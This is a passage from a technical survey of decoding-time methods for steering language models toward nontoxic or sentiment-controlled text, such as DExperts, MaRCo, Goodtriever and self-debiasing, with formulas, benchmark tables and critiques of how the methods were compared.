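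The DExperts paper also varied $\alpha$ from $-3.4$ to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. Sentiment changed smoothly, but perplexity rose as the steering got stronger. The paper settled on 3.2 because, beyond that, the same loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in sentiment.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Air-Decoding* that once the control strength passes a critical value, fluency drops rapidly and the text becomes unusable. They call this attribute collapse. In one of their examples, DExperts continues "The book" with "sucks" and then repeats variations of "waste of time" until the text ends.

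They attribute the collapse to the gap between words that carry the attribute and words that don't. In their example, a model must continue "The painting" in a positive tone. The word "good" has a probability of 0.1 under the positive model and 0.01 under the negative one, while "of" has 0.03 and 0.05. The DExperts ratios are therefore 10 and 0.6, and at $\alpha=2.4$, the value in their experiments, the formula multiplies the weight of "good" by 251 and that of "of" by 0.29. Even if the base model gives "of" 800 times the probability of "good", the steered model will pick "good" more often and write "The painting good".

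Air-Decoding, their own method, narrows this gap. It replaces each probability $p$ from the positive and negative models with

$$\tilde p=-\frac{1}{\ln p},$$

which keeps the order of the tokens but compresses the differences. For "good", 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.43 and 0.22, so the ratio shrinks from 10 to 2. For "of", it rises from 0.6 to 0.85. As in GeDi, the method then computes the probability that the text is positive and raises it to a power $\omega$. Instead of tuning whole models, Zhong and colleagues trained two prefixes, short sequences of vectors that go in front of the input while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed.

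The methods were tested on GPT-2 Medium with 15 prompts and 100 continuations per prompt, half positive and half negative. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews measured accuracy, and three annotators rated 100 texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Accuracy (percent) | Perplexity | Fluency, human rating | Sentiment, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.06 | 34.89 | 3.56 | 2.54 |
| GeDi | 94.23 | 169.86 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
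| DExperts | 94.74 | 51.99 | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.82 | 26.66 | 3.96 | 4.03 |

DExperts' accuracy was close to its 2021 result, though the classifier was trained on different reviews. Air-Decoding was only two percentage points more accurate, but annotators found its text much more fluent. Its continuations were less varied, with a Dist-2 of 0.55 compared with 0.65 for DExperts.

Without the compression step, Air-Decoding also lost fluency as $\omega$ increased. The compression therefore helps, but the "good" example doesn't fully explain why. Zhong and colleagues set $\omega$ to 140, and at that exponent even the compressed numbers in the example would favor "good" over "of" by a factor of more than $10^{22}$. The differences between real predictions must usually be much smaller. Zhong and colleagues leave the underlying reason to future research.

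Their sampling settings may also have made DExperts collapse more easily. They sampled from the top 200 tokens, while Liu and colleagues sampled from the base model's nucleus. The top 200 always include some very unlikely tokens that a large ratio can promote. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues saw a smooth curve up to $\alpha=3.4$.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a method that steers newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, by adding emotion vectors to their internal activations rather than editing logits. Moderate steering largely preserved the text's meaning, while stronger steering made the emotion clearer but changed the meaning more.

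### Later comparisons

Some later papers copied the 2021 figures instead of running DExperts again. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) lists DExperts at 33.20 percent on negative prompts and 40.21 percent on positive ones. These are the results for medium-sized experts, which did slightly worse than the large ones at steering sentiment in both directions.

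Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 systems on shared sets of prompts and averaged the results from three sentiment classifiers. DExperts came last, producing the intended sentiment in 50.4 percent of its texts, compared with 91.2 percent for GeDi.

However, 50.4 percent is what a system would score without steering, since half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative. According to the study's appendix, Lorandi and Belz ran DExperts with $\alpha=0.0$, which turns off the expert and anti-expert. Their score therefore almost certainly describes plain GPT-2 and shouldn't count as a failure to reproduce the original result.

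In the same study, GeDi scored 97.6 percent with one classifier and 81.0 percent with another, so differences of a few points between methods mean little when only one classifier measured them. Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 assistant, reached 90.7 percent with only an instruction in its prompt. It is much larger than GPT-2, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but it suggests that someone who only wants positive or negative text may no longer need a tuned expert and anti-expert.

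### Rewriting a sentence instead of continuing it

Rewriting is harder than continuing a prompt because the result must keep the content of the original. Liu and colleagues tried it with BART as the base model. BART learned to restore damaged text, so it tends to reproduce the sentence it reads. They steered it with the GPT-2 sentiment models and showed three examples:

- At $\alpha=-3.5$, a sentence that calls oat milk tasty and good for the environment becomes "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment."
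- At $\alpha=-4.0$, cats that play with yarn play with "rotten cereal" instead.
- At $\alpha=2.0$, a complaint about great food but horrible, rude staff becomes "A very nice restaurant".

The first rewrite reverses the original neatly, but the last omits both the food and the staff. BART takes the original sentence as input, while the expert and anti-expert receive only the words generated so far, so they push toward a positive sentence without any information about what it should contain. Liu and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and said rewriting would need further innovation.

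*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a method for rewriting toxic sentences. MaRCo, short for "mask and replace with context", first uses the expert and anti-expert to decide which words to change. The base model, expert and anti-expert are all versions of BART, with the expert tuned on nontoxic comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones.

The program hides one token at a time and has both tuned models predict what belongs in the gap. It measures their disagreement at position $i$ as

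$$d_i=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P^+\|P^-)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P^-\|P^+).$$

Hallinan and colleagues call this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but that measure compares each distribution with the average of the two, not with the other distribution. The program then masks every token whose disagreement is more than 1.2 times the sentence's average.

Next, it writes a new sentence token by token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z+\alpha_1z^+-\alpha_2z^-).$$

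The base model receives the original sentence, while the expert and anti-expert receive the masked version. The base model therefore tends to copy the original, and the other two counteract this mostly at the masked positions. If the difference between them at a masked position is too small to outweigh the base model, the output keeps the original word, which can correct some mistakes from the masking step.

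Unlike DExperts, MaRCo has separate weights for the expert and anti-expert. Hallinan and colleagues chose 1.5 for the expert and between 4.25 and 5.0 for the anti-expert. With unequal weights, predictions shared by the two models no longer cancel out.

The MaRCo paper compares its method with two earlier systems, CondBERT and ParaGeDi. CondBERT finds toxic words with a weighted word list and uses another model to replace them. ParaGeDi steers a paraphrasing model the way GeDi does. The test sentences came from a blog about microaggressions, from Social Bias Frames, a collection of biased online posts, and from DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table gives the average Perspective toxicity score and the perplexity.

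| | Microaggressions | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.272 / 70.2 | 0.344 / 88.8 | 0.578 / 220.4 |
| CondBERT | 0.148 / 88.7 | 0.190 / 131.1 | 0.293 / 200.2 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.172 / 120.8 | 0.192 / 100.0 | 0.323 / 240.2 |
| MaRCo | 0.141 / 39.1 | 0.186 / 48.8 | 0.277 / 128.8 |

MaRCo roughly halved the toxicity of the original sentences, but its lead over CondBERT was only 2 to 5 percent. Human raters saw a larger difference, judging MaRCo's version less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. MaRCo's advantage was greatest on subtle bias. For example, it removed the word "cotton", which no list of offensive words would include, from a joke that alludes to slavery. Both other systems left the word in.

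The raters found less of a difference in fluency. They marked 9.3 percent of MaRCo's sentences as ungrammatical, compared with 9.7 percent of CondBERT's, although MaRCo's perplexity was much lower. Hallinan and colleagues also tuned MaRCo more extensively, searching up to 648 combinations of settings on separate validation sentences but trying only two settings for CondBERT.

The MaRCo paper used BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's internal representations, to check whether rewrites kept the original meaning. MaRCo scored between 0.936 and 0.954, slightly below CondBERT and above ParaGeDi. However, a rewrite can score high and still reverse the original meaning. For example, MaRCo turned the taunt "Your brother is such a girl!" into "Your brother is such a great guy!", which keeps most of the words but changes an insult into a compliment. BERTScore also can't separate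 the toxic meaning a rewrite should remove from the harmless meaning it should keep.

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, tested DExperts on two newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one task, the models rewrote texts for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers, and GPT-4o judged the results. DExperts hit the target level in 35.06 percent of cases with the larger model and 15.58 percent with the smaller one. Their own method, SWAI, reached 84.53 and 71.11 percent. SWAI needs no tuned models because it uses token counts to find which tokens are typical of each reading level, then raises their logits when the base model already gives them a high probability.

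However, the comparison may be uneven. Averaged over the three levels, DExperts' precision is exactly one third, and its recall is one third of its accuracy. This would happen if every DExperts rewrite had the same target level. The SWAI figures cover all three levels.

DExperts controlled politeness better than reading level, with 68.83 percent accuracy on the larger model and 71.43 percent on the smaller one. A prompt alone reached 56.70 and 49.48 percent, and SWAI reached 77.20 and 79.20 percent. Politeness often depends on single words such as "please", which a token-by-token method can easily make more likely, whereas reading level also depends on how long and complex the sentences are.

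## Choosing the size and training data of the experts

Using DExperts requires choosing how large the expert and anti-expert should be and which texts to tune them on. For detoxification, small models and a few hundred comments achieve much of the effect.

### Small, medium and large experts

Liu and colleagues tuned an expert and an anti-expert at each of three GPT-2 sizes and used each pair to steer GPT-2 Large at $\alpha=2$. The last column gives the total tuning time for each pair on one GPU.

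| Parameters in each expert | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 3 hours |
| 355 million | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 8 hours |
| 774 million | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 16 hours |

The smaller experts reduced toxicity slightly more but made the output less fluent. The toxicity differences are close to noise. With 10,000 prompts, each toxicity probability has a standard error of about 0.003, so the gap of 0.010 between the small and large experts is only about twice its standard error. The small experts' higher perplexity is a clearer effect. The medium pair looks like the best choice here, since it matches the large pair's fluency with half the tuning time and faster generation.

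In sentiment control, the trend reversed on difficult prompts, and larger experts worked better. When the task was to continue negative prompts positively, the small experts succeeded 31.64 percent of the time and the large ones 36.42 percent. When the task was to continue positive prompts negatively, 45.25 percent of continuations were still positive with the small experts and 35.99 percent with the large ones. Here the larger experts had higher perplexity. On neutral prompts, size barely affected sentiment.

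Liu and colleagues don't explain these trends, so the explanations here are conjecture. Changing the models' size may partly act like changing the control strength. They used the same $\alpha$ for all sizes within each task, and the pair that steered most strongly also had the highest perplexity in both tasks. If the expert's and anti-expert's predictions differ more sharply in one pair than in another, the same $\alpha$ pushes the base model further. Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each size and comparing toxicity at equal perplexity would test this. The different demands of the two tasks may also matter. A small model can learn to recognize insults, which are often single words, but giving a grim sentence a plausible happy turn depends more on context.

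### The comments and reviews

The toxicity data comes from Jigsaw's competition on unintended bias in toxicity classification, for which human annotators labeled public comments. The sentiment data comes from SST-5.

| | Texts | Tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontoxic comments | 1,401,762 | 91.9 million | 1 |
| Toxic comments | 159,782 | 10.3 million | 1 |
| Positive reviews | 4,963 | 116,480 | 3 |
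| Negative reviews | 4,650 | 108,800 | 3 |

The reviews average only 23 tokens, about a sentence, and tuning both large sentiment models took just over six minutes.

If ten people rated a comment, it counted as toxic when at least five called it toxic, but as nontoxic only when none did. Leaving out the comments in between, as with reviews rated 3, gives the two models a clear contrast to learn, but it also removes the disputed cases, where a user might most want guidance.

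A toxicity label therefore records how many annotators objected to a comment, not how serious it was. A rude remark and a threat count equally once half of the annotators have marked them. The label also doesn't show which annotators objected. If two of ten annotators recognize a slur against their own group and the other eight miss it, the comment ends up in neither set. Liu and colleagues hoped later systems would adapt to users' different experiences with language, for instance with slurs that a group has reclaimed.

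### How much data is enough

Such adaptation is practical only if an anti-expert can learn from a small amount of text. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on five amounts, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens. For each amount, they trained the expert and the anti-expert for one pass through the data each and tested the pair on 1,000 prompts after every fifth of the pass.

The smallest set contained about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4 percent of the full toxic set, and tuning on it took about three minutes. The resulting expert and anti-expert lowered maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level, achieving roughly three quarters of the reduction that DExperts achieved with all the data, and adding more data lowered toxicity further.

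A likely reason is that GPT-2 had already learned abusive language from the web. Tuning then only has to make that language more probable, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it from scratch. If this is right, 650 comments would work less well for a kind of abuse that was rare in the original training data, such as a new coded insult. The test measured only general toxicity, as scored by Perspective.

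### Why both sets should come from the same source

If the expert and anti-expert are tuned on text from the same source, the style they share cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "article" has a probability of 0.002 under the base model and 0.02 under an anti-expert tuned on readers' comments, because commenters often refer to the article above. An expert tuned on harmless comments from the same sites would also give it about 0.02, so the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability would be about 1 and the word would keep its weight. An expert tuned on encyclopedia pages might give it 0.002, making the ratio 0.1. At $\alpha=2$, the formula would then divide the word's weight by 100, even though the word isn't toxic.

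The same applies to informal spelling, addressing the reader as "you", and anything else typical of a site. The two sets should therefore be as similar as possible in everything except the attribute.

In Liu and colleagues' results, the best evidence for this rule comes from the anti-expert-only form. Its perplexity was 52.02 and its Dist-3 was 0.73, compared with 32.41 and 0.84 for the full method. Liu and colleagues think the weaker contrast between the models probably caused the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the anti-expert-only form also amplifies the base model's own logits. A cleaner test would keep the full formula and replace only the expert, using one tuned on text from a different source.

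Toxic and nontoxic comments from the same source can still differ in topic. If toxic comments mention certain subjects more often, the anti-expert learns to predict those subjects, and the subtraction suppresses them along with the toxicity. Ideally, the amounts of text should match too, for the same reason that Merchant and Levy trained both of their small models on nearly the same data. The nontoxic expert in DExperts learned from nine times as many tokens as the anti-expert, so it may have learned the style of comments more thoroughly, in which case the ratio would slightly favor that style.

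### Steering a model through a commercial interface

The expert and anti-expert can be built from a different model than the one they steer. Liu and colleagues used their large GPT-2 pair to steer GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the three models' scores referred to the same tokens.

The interface returned log probabilities instead of logits, but the two differ only by a constant that rescaling removes. The program could therefore apply the usual formula to the 100 returned tokens, sample one, and send the extended text back for the next prediction. This takes one request per token, or 500 requests for 25 continuations of 20 tokens.

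With GPT-3 Ada as the base model, the expert and anti-expert reduced maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293 and toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. Both final scores were slightly lower than with GPT-2 as the base model. Liu and colleagues didn't report perplexity for this experiment. Ada was the smallest version of GPT-3 available, so the result doesn't show how well the pair would steer the version with 175 billion parameters.

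OpenAI's interface now shows fewer candidate tokens. A post in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* contains a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for this model, but none yet for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

Newer models are mostly reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, and these often return no probabilities. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in its 2025 documentation. Some later models, including GPT-5.4, return them only if the user turns reasoning off. It therefore seems possible to repeat the 2021 experiment with some of OpenAI's models, but not while they are reasoning.

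Steering a newer model through a chat interface would also be more awkward than in 2021. Twenty candidates for the next word are too few where many words are plausible. A chat interface produces a reply to a conversation, so after a program chooses the next word, the model may not continue from the middle of the sentence. The expert and anti-expert would need to use the newer model's tokenizer.

Another option in the interface is logit bias, a number that the user assigns to a token to make it more or less likely. OpenAI says that values between −1 and 1 have a mild effect, while −100 or 100 should ban a token or force its selection. In principle, a user could calculate $\alpha(z^+-z^-)$ locally and send it as the bias without seeing the base model's probabilities. But the user then couldn't discard unlikely tokens before adding the bias. If the interface truncates only afterward, extreme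 ratios could again promote tokens like "quinoa".

TIDE, the method of Saglam and Kalogerias, doesn't need token probabilities, but it has to change the prompt's embeddings. OpenAI's chat interface doesn't allow this, because it accepts only text, images, audio and files. Both methods are easier to use with models whose weights are public.

### Models with different vocabularies

Public weights don't solve the problem of mismatched tokenizers. If position 500 stands for "his" in one vocabulary and "blue" in another, adding the two logits is meaningless. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a method for rewriting toxic training texts, tunes a small toxic model that must still share the base model's vocabulary. It lowers the scores of only the tokens on which the two models differ most, and it calculates the strength from the size of the difference, so the user doesn't have to set it.

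Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, suggest changing only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, but they did not try it. Even when two tokens have the same spelling, their probabilities can measure different things. Suppose one vocabulary has a token for "history" and another builds the word from "his" and "tory". The second model's probability for "his" includes the cases where the word turns out to be "history", while the first model's does not.

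Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid this by working with single bytes, as Chan and colleagues do. Their program, ByteSampler, works as follows:

1. It lists all the ways to cover the text so far with tokens, where only the last token may extend beyond the end of the text.
2. It discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, because the model has not learned to predict them.
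3. It groups the remaining sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up their probabilities.

For example, suppose the text so far is "he grabbed h", and the model's probabilities after "he grabbed" are 0.5 for "her", 0.3 for "his" and 0.1 for "him". The next byte is "e" in the first case and "i" in the other two. If we ignore all other words, the probability of "e" is $0.5/0.9$, or 56 percent, and the probability of "i" is 44 percent. All models converted this way assign probabilities to the same set of bytes, so a program can add and subtract their log probabilities.

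Converting a model with ByteSampler loses very little. On English text, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.87 bits per character with ByteSampler and 0.85 in its original form, where lower is better. Hayase and colleagues also tested steering, though not for toxicity. They used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 as the expert and the untuned one as the anti-expert for Llama 3.1 8B, an application known as proxy-tuning. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 55.3 to 76.6 percent, while the small expert alone reached 51.9 percent.

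The main drawback is again speed, because all three models must contribute to the choice of every byte and English tokens averaged about 4.5 characters in their data. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), which describes an earlier conversion, notes that models could instead predict tokens from the largest set that all the vocabularies share. This would be faster and should be equally accurate if the probabilities are converted properly.

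Working in bytes also changes the steered distribution, because the program rescales the combined scores after every byte. After "h", the ratio for "i" reflects "his" and "him" together, before the next byte distinguishes them. Per-token normalization has the same weakness, but in larger steps. ByteSampler also doesn't make commercial models easy to steer, because it sums probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and an interface that returns probabilities for only 20 tokens doesn't provide enough of them.

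### Looking up comments instead of tuning models

Expert and anti-expert predictions can also be made without tuning any model. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two models with two searchable stores, one built from toxic comments and the other from nontoxic ones. For each token in a comment, the store holds the token and a vector that the base model computes to represent the words before it.

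During generation, the program takes the base model's vector for the current text, $f(c)$, and finds the stored vectors $k_i$ closest to it. Each of these neighbors votes for the token $v_i$ that followed it, and closer neighbors have more weight:

$$P_{\text{store}}(v)\;\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=v}\exp\left(-\frac{d(k_i,f(c))}{T}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the vectors and a higher temperature $T$ evens out the votes. The nontoxic store's prediction then takes the place of $P^+$ in the DExperts formula, and the toxic store's that of $P^-$. A follow-up paper, *From One to Many* (2024), used 1,024 neighbors, $T=200$ and $\alpha=2$.

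Perplexity depends heavily on the number of neighbors. It was about 2,000 with 1,024 toxic neighbors and one nontoxic neighbor, compared with about 30 with 1,024 neighbors from each store. A single neighbor can support only one token, which probably makes that token far too likely.

Pozzobon and colleagues ran DExperts again in their own code, so the scores in this table come from the same period.

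| | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 0.85 |
| DExperts, large | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, tuned on Goodtriever's data | 0.21 | 0.03 | 23.11 | 0.66 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 | 0.83 |
| Goodtriever, toxic store only | 0.23 | 0.04 | 38.51 | 0.82 |

Goodtriever comes close to DExperts. Removing its nontoxic store hardly changes toxicity but raises perplexity by 42 percent, which again suggests that harmless comments from the same source mainly protect fluency. The rerun also helps interpret the mixed scores in the table from Yidou-Weng and colleagues. Against a GPT-2 baseline of about 0.25, DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by 92 percent, close to the 94 percent for LTLA.

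Goodtriever took 0.0189 seconds per continuation, 43 percent less than DExperts, because it runs only one language model. Pozzobon and colleagues also count a third as many parameters for Goodtriever as for DExperts, but their count excludes the stores, which at full size hold one vector for each of 51 million tokens. If each vector has 1,280 numbers, as in GPT-2 Large, and each number takes two bytes, the uncompressed stores would fill about 131 gigabytes.

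Much smaller stores work nearly as well, and Pozzobon and colleagues used them to compare amounts of data and types of label:

| Source of the comments | Labels | Toxic / nontoxic tokens | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Human | 9.4 million / 41.7 million | 0.22 |
| Jigsaw | Human | 640,000 / 857,000 | 0.22 |
| Jigsaw | Perspective | 600,000 / 900,000 | 0.18 |

Removing more than 90 percent of the data had no effect, but replacing human labels with Perspective's lowered toxicity noticeably. Pozzobon and colleagues were surprised that automatic labels did better than human ones. A simple explanation is that Perspective also scored the results, so the store it labeled was built on the same measure of toxicity as the test. Human readers might prefer the text from the human-labeled store.

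They also varied the size of each store separately, which Liu and colleagues had not done with their two training sets. With 10 million tokens in the toxic store, perplexity fell from 98 to 29 as the nontoxic store grew from 500,000 to 40 million tokens, so someone who already has a large toxic collection would benefit from adding more nontoxic text. Continuations became noticeably less varied when the toxic store held fewer than 500,000 tokens.

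Stores are also easier to update than tuned models. Pozzobon and colleagues added toxic comments about five demographic groups, one group after another. When they kept tuning a DExperts anti-expert on each new group, its results did not improve, because it forgot what it had learned about earlier groups. With Goodtriever, they only had to add the new comments to the store, and it performed nearly as well as an anti-expert tuned from scratch on all the groups at every stage.

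### Training a prompt instead of a whole model

Niu and colleagues reduce the anti-expert to 100 virtual tokens, which are trained vectors placed before the text, like the prefixes in Air-Decoding. For GPT-2 Large, this takes 128,000 trained parameters instead of 774 million. The base model being steered also serves as the anti-expert when the virtual tokens are added, so one copy of the weights is enough, although each step still requires two predictions.

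They trained the virtual tokens on about 160,000 toxic comments from the Jigsaw data and used no nontoxic ones. Their method, DetoxiGen, also subtracts probabilities instead of logits, which worked better in their first experiments:

$$\tilde P(v)\;\propto\;P(v)+\alpha\big(P(v)-P^-(v)\big).$$

The program first keeps only the base model's nucleus. It then clips the results to between zero and one and rescales them. Niu and colleagues chose $\alpha=5$. With that value and the invented probabilities from the "he grabbed" example, "her" gets $0.50+5(0.50-0.60)=0$, "his" gets 0.80, and "the" stays at 0.20.

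Unlike a ratio, this formula limits how much a token's probability can increase. Before rescaling, the increase is at most a factor of $1+\alpha$, so at $\alpha=5$ "quinoa", with a probability of 0.001, could reach at most 0.006. The reductions are much harsher. At this setting, the formula bans every token whose probability under the anti-expert is at least 1.2 times that under the base model, including harmless words that are common in toxic comments.

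DetoxiGen detoxifies about as well as DExperts and raises perplexity less. It had a maximum toxicity of 0.254, a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.54. Niu and colleagues present this as a large improvement on DExperts, but they took the DExperts scores in their table from 2021, when unsteered GPT-2 Large scored as more toxic. In their own measurements on 1,000 validation prompts, the unsteered model had a maximum toxicity of 0.499 and a toxicity probability of 0.400. DetoxiGen reduced these by 49 and 71 percent, compared with reductions of 40 and 75 percent for DExperts in its original experiment. Perplexity rose by 10 percent with DetoxiGen, compared with 27 percent with DExperts.

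Like DetoxiGen, the anti-expert-only form of DExperts needs only toxic data, but it raised perplexity far more. The two methods differ in both the training and the arithmetic, and Niu and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Virtual tokens may help because they alter the model less than full tuning does, so the subtraction would pick up fewer unrelated differences.

Niu and colleagues also paired models of different sizes. These are their results with GPT-2 Large as the base model:

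| Size of the anti-expert | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.340 | 0.215 | 25.77 |
| Medium | 0.322 | 0.197 | 27.57 |
| Large | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.54 |
| XL | 0.314 | 0.175 | 37.08 |

Niu and colleagues found that, for nearly every GPT-2 and Llama 2 model they tried, DetoxiGen removed the most toxicity when the anti-expert was the same size as the base model. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose small experts did slightly better than large ones in DExperts. The two results are compatible if the models that need to match in size are the ones the formula compares. DExperts compares an expert with an anti-expert of the same size, so the peculiarities of small models largely cancel. DetoxiGen compares the anti-expert with the base model, so the subtraction also includes any differences due to size. Niu and colleagues similarly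 suggest that models with the same underlying weights make more compatible predictions.

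## Self-debiasing: a prompt in place of a tuned anti-expert

Niu and colleagues had to train their virtual tokens. Three years earlier, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) had replaced the anti-expert with a plain-text prompt that needs no training. The method, self-debiasing, runs the same model twice for every token, first on the text so far and then on the same text preceded by an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat:", which makes threats more likely. It then lowers the probability of every token that was more likely in the second run.

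### How the penalty works

Let $P(v)$ be a token's probability in the first run and $P^-(v)$ its probability in the second, which takes the anti-expert's place. The rule uses the difference between them,

$$\Delta(v)=P(v)-P^-(v),$$

and multiplies the ordinary probability by a penalty only if this difference is negative:

$$\tilde P(v)\;\propto\;P(v)\cdot\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta(v)\ge 0\\ \max\big(0.01,\;e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}\big) & \text{if }\Delta(v)<0.\end{cases}$$

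The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Schick and colleagues added the floor of 0.01 because some penalties were so severe that the token's probability rounded to zero, and a single zero can make perplexity infinite.

The table shows the multiplier for three tokens with invented probabilities. The last column gives each token's multiplier in the anti-expert-only form of DExperts, $(P/P^-)^\alpha$.

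| First run → second run | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=50$ | $\lambda=100$ | Anti-expert only, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 → 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |

The first token's probability rises by 0.10, so at $\lambda=10$ the multiplier is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. At $\lambda=50$ the multiplier would be 0.007, but the floor raises it to 0.01. The second token becomes ten times as likely, but its probability rises by only 0.009, so at $\lambda=10$ it loses 9 percent of its weight. DExperts works with ratios, so it penalizes the second token more than the first.

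The third token shows that self-debiasing is one-sided. DExperts boosts tokens to which the anti-expert assigns low probability, but self-debiasing does not. Since its multipliers never exceed one, a token like "quinoa" can't dominate the distribution. If we use the anti-expert's invented probabilities from the "he grabbed" example for the second run, "her" falls from 0.50 to 0.27 at $\lambda=10$. "His" and "the" keep their ratio of 3 to 2, as they do when Dekoninck and colleagues subtract a union.

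Because self-debiasing penalizes words based on differences in probability, it does little to suppress rare ones. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of each of 20 insults from 0.001 to 0.01. Their combined probability rises from 2 to 20 percent, yet at $\lambda=10$ each keeps 91 percent of its weight. DetoxiGen also uses differences but subtracts them directly, so it would ban all 20. Self-debiasing's weakness matters less in the experiments by Schick and colleagues, which used beam search, where rare words seldom appear.

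Self-debiasing is also weak where the model is nearly certain. If a token already has a probability of 0.95, the second run can raise it by at most 0.05, so at $\lambda=10$ the multiplier can't fall below 0.61. This may be why one published example didn't change. Its prompt quotes a police report in which a man swears at a woman, and GPT-2 XL continues it by repeating "I'm going to kill you" three times, both with and without self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$.

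To avoid several kinds of text at once, the program runs the model again with each description and uses the largest increase. With six descriptions, the model makes seven predictions per token, compared with three for DExperts. But there is only one set of weights to store, and nobody has to collect toxic comments. A user can also choose which descriptions to apply. Schick and colleagues give the example of a crime writer who wants to allow violent language but reduce other offensive text.

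### Can a model recognize what it should avoid?

The second run is useful only if the model has learned what threats or sexually explicit texts look like. Schick and colleagues tested this by putting a sentence in quotation marks, asking "Does the above text contain a threat?", and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They call the ability to recognize such text self-diagnosis.

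They tested it on six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each attribute, they used 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2, made up of the 10,000 most likely to have the attribute according to Perspective and the 10,000 least likely.

The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective in 72.7 percent of cases on average. The largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3 percent. These figures would probably be lower on borderline sentences, which the selection left out.

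The wording of the question affected performance in unexpected ways. Almost every model did much worse when the words "Question:" and "Answer:" were removed. When the question asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

### Results on provocative prompts

In the main test, Schick and colleagues had GPT-2 XL generate 20-token continuations of 1,225 prompts from the challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts. They applied all six descriptions together. The table gives the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, first for toxicity and then as an average over the six attributes.

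| | Toxicity | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without steering | 61.1 | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 45.7 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=50$ | 34.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=100$ | 29.5 | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| Keywords only, $\lambda=100$ | 36.9 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5 | 27.2 | – |
| Banned words and self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 36.5 | 22.2 | – |
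| DAPT | 51.5 | 32.8 | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 40.8 | 25.0 | 18.9 |

At $\lambda=10$, self-debiasing removed about a quarter of the unwanted text while barely raising perplexity. At $\lambda=100$, it removed more than half, but perplexity rose by 22 percent. It also helped when combined with a word list or DAPT. Replacing the descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "violent" worked less well, so the model seems to use the fuller wording.

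These percentages aren't comparable with the toxicity probabilities for DExperts, which are based on the most toxic of 25 continuations. The perplexities aren't comparable either, because Liu and colleagues measured how well another model predicted the generated text, whereas Schick and colleagues measured how well the steered model predicted Wikipedia articles. DAPT was also at a disadvantage here because it was trained on 10,000 documents instead of about 150,000.

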